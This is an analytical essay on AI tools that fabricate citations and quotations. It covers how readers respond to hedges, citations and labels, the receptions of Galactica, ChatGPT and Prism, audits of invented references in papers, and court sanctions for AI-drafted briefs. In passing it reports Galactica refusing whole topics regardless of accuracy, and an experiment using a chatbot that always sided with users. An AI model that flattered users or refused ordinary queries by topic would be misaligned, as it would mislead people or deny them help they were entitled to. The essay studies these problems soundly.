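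Checking citations takes time. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps to check a short excerpt, or roughly four per citation, and ran out of its 30-step allowance on 30% of excerpts. At that pace, a full check of the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take thousands of steps. GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right.

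Checking whether a case is still good law depends on a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Westlaw and Lexis have one, but CourtListener doesn't record whether a precedent still stands. Even with a citator, a tool can cite a valid case for a rule that has been overruled. In response to a query from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test as current abortion law. It linked to a case that had not been overruled, with a positive citator signal that reflected only the status of that case. The "undue burden" test came from an older case that the linked opinion described, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

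Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers of these services routinely bill up to $100 per query, whereas Canada has a free national database that one tribunal expects litigants to search for themselves. With only one case, the injured passenger can't spread the cost of a subscription over hundreds of matters as a US law firm can.

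## How people read hedges, citations and product labels

If a product hasn't verified a citation, the reader has to decide whether to check it. The product's name and advertising first set an expectation, so a lawyer who opens a legal research tool expects real cases. The answer then strengthens or weakens that expectation, depending on how fluent it is, how sure it sounds and whether it comes with sources. After that, the lawyer either looks up a cited case such as *Varghese* or pastes it into the brief unchecked.

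A standard based on an assistant's marketed role works only if hedges, citations and product labels track reliability. Letting a chatbot fabricate more than a legal tool makes sense only if the chatbot's users know to check more. If people trust both equally, chatbot users will get more errors and won't catch them.

Many people already trust general models on serious subjects. The survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found relatively high trust in models' answers on health and legal matters. Trust was lower for personal relationships, though 38% of respondents still had at least some. Regular use was the strongest predictor of trust, but a survey can't show whether using models builds trust or people who already trust them use them more.

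### What readers make of an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident readers were in those answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

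One way to score confidence is to measure how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, while participants who read the models' default explanations scored about 60%. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of this. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

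A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and they trusted bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with bare statements (57%). A research aid that writes long reports may therefore seem more reliable than a terse chatbot running on the same model.

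The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right because the researchers chose many that the models were unsure about. People probably overestimate the accuracy of current products by less on everyday questions.

### What hedges change

Wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have little other information. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, although it means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

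The effect was smaller with full answers from a real product. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong, and everyone could search the web. In two groups, a random half of the answers included a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

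| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's accuracy, but the improvement from impersonal hedges was too small to rule out chance. Both groups did worse than people who had no AI answers and mostly searched for themselves, but the AI was wrong half the time, which made it easy to do better without it.

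That error rate also explains how random hedges could help. They don't indicate which answers are wrong, but when half of the answers are, almost any extra caution improves readers' accuracy. Within the impersonal group, a hedge lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. On those figures, a hedge helps only if the answer has at least a 44% chance of being wrong, or roughly 30% for first-person hedges. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a legal tool that is right 90% of the time would make its readers less accurate by hedging at random.

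First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but impersonal hedges didn't lower it. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they seem to protect users less.

Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer. With these responses, participants' estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

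Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however, because they had no better source to consult. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. In the medical study, participants could search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A good hedge is therefore more useful to a lawyer, who can look up *Varghese*, than to the injured passenger.

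### What citations change

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added about 0.39 points to trust and random ones about 0.13.

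The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but its evidence is thin. Random citations scored 0.13 points higher than no citations, and the paper didn't test that difference separately. Its analysis also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers interpret this as participants checking answers they already doubted, but checking may itself have lowered their trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking can be a routine instead of a sign of suspicion. Lawyers, for example, should look up a case before citing it in a filing, however much they trust the tool.

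Real sources can help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

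| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, sources alone would lead to the most correct decisions only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding an explanation would lead to more correct decisions overall, though people would also accept more wrong answers.

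These links were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result can't be extended to fabricated links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Among those shown a wrong answer with sources, people who opened a link ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. In a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the rate of opening sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the main experiment. A company that observes users in a test session may therefore overestimate how often they check sources at home.

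When choosing between products, people also reward citations that don't support the answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous AI search products. Answers with more citations tended to win. A one-unit advantage in citations on the study's scale corresponds to winning about 55% of otherwise even contests.

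For about 800 of these conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters hardly distinguished between them. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But a developer who trained a model on such votes could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

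People seem to be more discerning about citations in answers to research questions. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, were less influenced by the number of citations and preferred relevant, correctly attributed ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

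This gives some support to a role-based standard, since a research aid's audience may punish bad sourcing that a general product's audience would miss. But readers can spot a mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list without opening any sources, and that check would not catch a fabricated paper that appears correctly in both.

### What a label changes

Few, if any, published experiments have shown people the same answer under a specialised product name and a general one. The closest studies mostly compare human labels with AI labels, and the effects they found are small.

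In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), health information had an average trust score of 3.80 when labelled as coming from professionals and 3.67 when labelled as coming from AI. Text from a language model with a human label scored highest, at 3.92. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) gave 100 participants medical answers labelled "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The labels made little difference to most ratings. They affected how trustworthy accurate answers seemed, but the "Doctor" label had no clear effect on how trustworthy inaccurate ones seemed.

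Labels can also change an impression without changing a decision. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a text about a policy seem less accurate but didn't significantly change support for the policy. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly affect their judgments of specific scenarios, but "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

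An official-sounding role can even make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers, who in straightforward cases followed 84.7% of correct answers but also 58.7% of incorrect ones. Presenting the chatbot as a health department tool slowed the workers down and made them better at accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. But the workers were trained users who knew the subject, and the injured passenger might simply defer to an official name.

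These results suggest that a confident tone or a long explanation would change how much people believe an answer more than calling the product a legal assistant would. The name may have more effect on who uses the product and what they ask it, but none of these experiments measured that. A direct test would show lawyers and laypeople the same answers, some citing *Varghese*, under a legal name and a general one, and count how many people looked up the case under each name.

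### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is the simplest way to correct a reader's expectations, but models have largely stopped giving it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

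The fall is real but easy to overstate. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers counted only statements about the model's own limits, so "see your doctor" didn't qualify. They also reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays beneath the chat. The study reports a similar fall for medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That average is hard to reconcile with the rates of 26% to 69% it gives for one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

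The remaining disclaimers didn't always appear where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all years, they accompanied 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions. For images, however, models added more disclaimers to high-risk cases, such as mammograms that suggested cancer.

Restoring the disclaimers might not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation that said "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This result doesn't show whether people overlooked the banner or read it and learned nothing new.

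A more specific banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't reliably change how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices that a chatbot "may make mistakes" have the same weakness. Flattery may be harder to discount than a false fact, and they point out that fact-checkers' warnings do reduce belief in false content. But those warnings concern a particular claim, while a banner covers every answer.

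### Hedging every answer

A uniform disclaimer can remind people that errors happen, but a hedge has to vary with the model's confidence to show them where to look. Suppose a legal tool gives 1,000 citations, of which 100 are false. If it hedges every citation, each one still has a 10% chance of being false, and a careful lawyer has to check all 1,000. If it hedges only 150, including 80 of the 100 false ones, the lawyer can find those 80 by checking 150 citations.

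Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. The disclaimer would reflect how much harm a mistake could do but not how likely a mistake is, so a correct answer about a dangerous drug would carry the same warning as an incorrect one.

Constant hedging might also teach people to ignore hedges, but the hedging studies were too short to show it, since each tested people in a single session. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues checked citations about as often at the end of ten questions as at the beginning, and finding a random citation didn't lower their trust in later answers. However, the ten questions took only 17 minutes, so the results are a poor guide to how people behave over months of daily use.

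Participants' comments in the medical study suggest how people might learn to ignore hedges. Most of those who saw a hedge thought the system had difficulty with that question, which is a reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who believes that has no reason to check a hedged answer more than any other, and they would be right if the product hedged every answer.

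Hedging only some answers creates a different risk, because readers may assume the unhedged ones have been verified. In the medical study, people who saw impersonal hedges on some answers agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged ones, compared with 80.9% agreement in the group that saw no hedges. The researchers didn't test that difference, and it may be due to chance. In the legal example, though, 20 false citations have no hedge, and a lawyer who has learned to rely on the hedges will file them unchecked.

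## How scientists received assistants launched for research

Scientists can check an assistant's answers better than most readers, at least in their own fields. Their reactions to products launched for research therefore give some evidence on whether people judge an assistant by the role it is marketed for. The evidence is messy because no two launches differed only in their advertising.

### Galactica

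Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public demo on 15 November 2022. Its training text included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised that it could summarize academic literature, solve maths problems, generate wiki articles and write scientific code. In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues proposed that language models replace search engines as the way people access scientific knowledge.

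Galactica had no database of papers to consult. Taylor and colleagues marked each reference in the training text and wrote it as a title and an author's surname, so the model learned to continue a passage with text in that format. They also tried identifying papers by code instead of title. Titles gave more accurate citations, but smaller models were more prone to inventing them.

The team then measured how often the largest model named the right paper and compared the results with those of methods that search an index of real references.

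| What the model had to cite | Galactica | Best search method |
|---|---|---|
| The paper behind a machine-learning concept | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The paper behind a concept from another field | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| The reference at a given point in an arXiv paper | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica was more accurate than the search methods in every comparison, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish between two kinds of error. When a search method fails, it returns the wrong real paper, while Galactica could return a paper that doesn't exist.

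Taylor and colleagues knew that the model wasn't ready for everyday use. It scored only 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on subjects such as health and law, and they concluded that carefully chosen training data wasn't enough to fix this. They also called a way of verifying output "critical for production applications", but Meta opened the demo to the public without one.

Testers of Galactica quickly found invented references. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, posted examples of it crediting real researchers with nonexistent papers, according to Vice. The data scientist Tariq Desai told Analytics India Magazine that when he asked for a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS, the answer was wrong and its citations were invented, though he found Galactica useful for mathematics (*Why Meta Took Down its 'Hallucinating' AI Model Galactica?*).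 The researcher Gary Marcus reported that 85% of a wiki article it wrote about him was incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Writing in The Conversation, Snoswell and Burgess described explanations that used the right terms from their own fields but confused related algorithms.

Other tests were closer to pranks. When AI Weirdness asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened, Galactica gave the year 1939 and a nonexistent history of the laser. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later complained that journalists had asked the model about topics outside its domain. His complaint is fair when the question is about the medical uses of Bigfoot's toenails, but it doesn't apply to the tests by Black, who asked about subjects he knew, or Desai, who requested a literature review, a use Meta had advertised.

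Some complaints were about refusals. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that searching for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results. The demo therefore did decline to answer some queries, but it did so based on their topic, regardless of how likely its answer was to be right.

Every answer carried a warning that output might be unreliable and that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". Several critics thought this contradicted the advertising. In reactions collected by The Algorithmic Bridge, the linguist Emily Bender mocked Meta for offering access to all of humanity's knowledge while warning that the model made things up. Mark Riedl, an AI professor, suggested not naming a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, a science-fiction compendium of knowledge, unless people could trust the model. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, in coverage reposted by World Culture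 Pictorial, thought the underlying problem was that Meta had pitched an autocomplete game as a place to get facts.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, but left the models available to researchers. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo. He compared it to a driving assistant, a convenience that doesn't replace thinking for yourself. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was a research project and that people "suddenly" had "a product expectation". She also said it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training.

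Taylor was harder on the team, writing "We should have known better" in comments that Willison (2023) quotes. He said that eight overstretched people had released a base model, one with no further training as an assistant, "without checks". They wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, and they relied on four disclaimers on the demo to set expectations.

Pineau's claim that others mistook a research project for a product is only partly convincing, because Meta's own list of uses encouraged the mistake. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) also contrasts Meta's promotion with the model's poor output, and traces the gap to how the model works. It raises two other objections that would apply even if every reference were real. The first is that language models can't form strong hypotheses, though that claim looks weaker now that models contribute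 to new mathematics. The second is that a model which decides what scientists read would leave less room for chance discoveries.

### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with much the same fault. The company admitted on the launch page that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". ChatGPT first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were entirely fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's. These figures aren't comparable with Galactica's, but they give no reason to think that ChatGPT invented fewer references.

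The public reaction was nevertheless much warmer. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, according to an account that Willison quotes. The highest guess in an employees' betting pool had been 100,000 users in the first week.

The marketed role is an obvious explanation. Meta presented its assistant as a source of scientific knowledge, while OpenAI presented its assistant as something to talk to, so an invented paper broke Meta's promise more clearly than OpenAI's. But the launches also differed in other ways.

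| | Galactica demo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model that continues a text | Further training on conversations and human rankings of answers |
| Refusals | No results for some topics | Could decline in conversation and explain why |
| Interface | Produced articles, reviews and summaries | Gave replies that the user could question |
| Company | Meta, which many people distrusted | OpenAI, then much less familiar to the public |
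| First users | Many academics, testing it on their own subjects | A large general public |

Training probably explains some of the most ridiculous examples, since a base model completes any citation a user begins. ChatGPT's extra training made it better at behaving like an assistant, which includes sometimes correcting the user, but didn't stop it from inventing references. The chat interface may also have helped ChatGPT, since a false statement in a chat looks less official than one in a formatted article, though no experiment isolated this effect.

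Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that the reaction was partly due to Meta's reputation, and that people would have given a more trusted or less famous company more leeway. Two other Meta releases offer a rough check on this. BlenderBot, a general chatbot that Meta put online in August 2022, was also criticized for offensive and untrue statements, despite its casual role. Llama, a general model released in February 2023, was a success among AI researchers despite Meta's name. Meta had made researchers apply for access to Llama, which LeCun said was because of the "vitriol" over Galactica. Galactica and BlenderBot were both open demos, which may have mattered as much as the role or the company.

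The audience is also a serious rival explanation. Specialists noticed ChatGPT's faults immediately, and DeepLearning.AI titled its report *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. Oxford researchers Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter later called language models in general a direct threat to science, according to the university's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*. Scientists therefore didn't excuse general models, but ChatGPT had millions of other users who wanted it for other things.

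Those users would also have seen fewer fabricated references, because few of them asked for any. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a test of ten later models, found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request them. A product advertised for science attracts requests for references, which expose this weakness. The advertised role can therefore affect how often people encounter fabrications, even if it doesn't affect how strictly they judge them.

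The role Meta marketed Galactica for probably contributed to its reception by shaping what people expected of it and what they asked it. The comparison with ChatGPT can't show how much the role contributed.

### Prism and the fear of too many papers

OpenAI launched its own product for scientists on 27 January 2026. *Introducing Prism* (2026) describes a free online workspace, with GPT-5.2 built in, where any number of co-authors can write a paper together. Researchers can draft and revise the paper with the model, search for related literature and add it to the manuscript, organize citations, and turn a whiteboard equation into LaTeX, the typesetting code many scientists use. OpenAI marketed Prism for a narrower role than Galactica's, as a place to write rather than a store of knowledge.

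The announcement doesn't mention checking references. OpenAI responded to concerns about them by saying that researchers must still verify their own citations. This is close to LeCun's comparison with a driving assistant.

However, researchers worried most about the volume of papers these tools would produce. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* quotes an Ars Technica report that researchers expected Prism to add to a flood of low-quality papers. Galactica had faced the same complaint. The researcher Dan Elton pointed out that Meta had described scientists as buried under papers and then built a model that could generate limitless text.

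A paper with perfect references can still waste a reviewer's week. A higher confidence threshold or a citation lookup would not prevent this, and better accuracy could make it worse. Techdirt notes that machine-written fake papers are often easy to spot because they lack polish, which a tool like Prism can supply. The developer can't solve this problem by making the model more honest, but journals can respond to the volume of papers by requiring authors to disclose AI use or by hiring more reviewers.

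The two problems interact. Suppose a tool halves the number of fabricated references in each paper but triples the number of papers. The literature gains 50% more fabricated references than before, even though the tool has become more reliable by any test of its answers.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, for work that included scientific reviews. CNN reported the following month that employees found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but complained that it had invented studies. Its users were trained reviewers with access to the literature, so they were well placed to catch this, but every check took up some of the time Elsa was supposed to save.

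### How many invented references reach print

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their method has four steps:

1. Extract the title of each reference and look for a match in two large scholarly databases. This accounted for 95.1% of references.
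2. Use a language model to remove references that aren't academic, such as news stories, and to repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Search for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. Compare the unmatched share with its level before language models came into wide use, and treat the excess as hallucinated.

The last step matters because some references failed to match long before ChatGPT, through typing errors or gaps in the databases.

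| Collection | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The estimate is probably low, because the method checks only titles and so misses citations that pair a real title with the wrong authors. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so peer-reviewed journals have the problem too.

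Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one than with wholly fake papers.

Black warned in 2022 that researchers would receive citations for papers they never wrote. Zhao and colleagues found this happening on arXiv. Many authors named in hallucinated references don't seem to exist, but those who do had published 68.8% more than authors named in comparable real references. The researchers citing hallucinated references tended to be inexperienced. Before 2023, last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had published about 62% less than last authors on similar papers, but by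 2025 the gap had largely closed. Their rapid rise in output gives some support to the worry about volume.

In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues instead identified individual fabricated references. They examined 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

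The total was 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to ThePrint. That is only half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number the database assigns to each paper, and excluded the other 23%. An invented paper has no identifier, so this exclusion probably removed many fabrications. The larger audit is therefore better evidence of how many fabricated references there are, although the letter is better evidence that particular references are false.

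### Why the audits can't rank products

Neither audit shows whether a research product or a casual chatbot produced a false reference. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess across millions of references without classifying any individual one as hallucinated. Topaz and colleagues identify individual references but couldn't determine their cause. According to Practical Neurology, they gave paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes.

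A printed reference also doesn't show which software was used to produce it. An author might find a paper with a research aid, draft the paragraph in ChatGPT and format the bibliography in Prism, or copy a false reference from someone else's article. The style of a fabricated reference does little to identify its source either. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier trained to recognize fabricated citations from features such as their short author lists. It worked nearly as well on models it hadn't seen, so those features are largely common to different companies' models.

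Knowing which product supplied each false reference still wouldn't be enough to compare error rates. Suppose authors take 900,000 references from a general chatbot that invents 1% of them, and 100,000 from a research aid that invents 3%. If nobody checks them, the chatbot accounts for 9,000 of the 12,000 false references in print, although its references are one-third as likely to be false. An auditor would also need to know how many references each product supplied and how many false ones its users removed.

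The timing is weak evidence that products built for research have added to the problem. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically. But general chatbots gained search features in the same period, and many more people were using them. Controlled tests of citation accuracy are a better way to compare products.

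### Penalties for authors

Conferences and journals penalize the author, no matter which product invented the reference. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, rejects papers with hallucinated references without review and treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics. It does the same to papers that rely heavily on language models without disclosing it. Reviewers who post very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references can have their own submissions rejected.

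This is a strict standard, but a penalty deters people only if someone finds the hallucinated reference. arXiv's moderators screen submissions for general quality and don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found hallucinated citations at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past moderation.

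Journals caught few of the remaining hallucinated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they did not vary consistently with a journal's standing.

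Correction after publication is even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected. The letter recommends that journals check references automatically at submission, screen papers they have already published, and record fabricated references as a separate category of research-integrity problem.

Automatic checks will need care because false references are spreading into the databases they use. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of the work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented paper would pass as real if enough authors copied the citation.

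## How courts treat false citations from general and legal tools

Courts, like journals, hold the person who submits a false citation responsible for it. They have ruled on false citations from both general chatbots and products sold to lawyers, so their decisions offer some evidence on whether they apply a different standard when a tool is marketed for legal work.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

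In US federal trial courts, the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It works in steps:

1. A lawyer signs the filing.
2. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes existing law supports the filing's legal claims, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law.
3. If the lawyer later learns that a claim has no support, the lawyer must stop relying on it.
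4. A judge who doubts a citation can order the lawyer to explain it, through what lawyers call a show-cause order.
5. If the explanation fails, the judge can impose a penalty, such as a fine or payment of the other side's fees.

None of these steps depends on how the lawyer produced the text. According to Thyagarajan, the judge in *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a Kansas patent case, held in February 2026 that all five lawyers who signed filings with invented citations had broken Rule 11. The result is similar when the unchecked work comes from a person. Thomson Reuters describes a New Mexico immigration case, *Deghani v. Castro*, in which a freelance lawyer supplied a brief containing hallucinated cases. The lawyer who hired the freelancer hadn't checked the brief, and the court referred that lawyer to the state bar.

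*Mata v. Avianca* was the first high-profile case of this kind. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court opinion from the Fifth Circuit, recounts that the *Mata* brief cited seven nonexistent cases. Looking up the citation for one of them, *Varghese*, would have exposed it, because the citation led to a different case. The invented panel of judges in *Varghese* included Patrick Higginbotham, a real Fifth Circuit judge. In June 2023 the *Mata* court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. The finding concerned the lawyers' conduct, not their choice of ChatGPT.

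After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments objected that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder of those rules on its website.

### False quotations from a legal product

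In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit applied the same duty to the use of a product made for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking crimes and was appealing a sentence increase for a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a main brief and a reply.

The main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious, because CoCounsel is the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw. They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited, one attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions. The sources were real, but the judges couldn't find similar wording anywhere else, so these weren't real quotations attached to the wrong case.

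The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a leadership enhancement in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set aside an enhancement because of how the lower court counted participants, an issue irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed others, although the defendant had admitted doing so.

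In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority and to say who had written the briefs and whether AI was involved. Howe answered that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and repeated the process for the reply brief. The office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and Howe was unfamiliar with it. Howe accepted full responsibility for failing to check the output and pointed to a 40-year career without discipline.

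The court acknowledged Howe's candour but removed him from the case and denied him any pay for the appeal. It sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and to its own chief judge, who would consider discipline. It then appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates the original brief to 21 October 2025, so Farris lost more than five months through no fault of his own.

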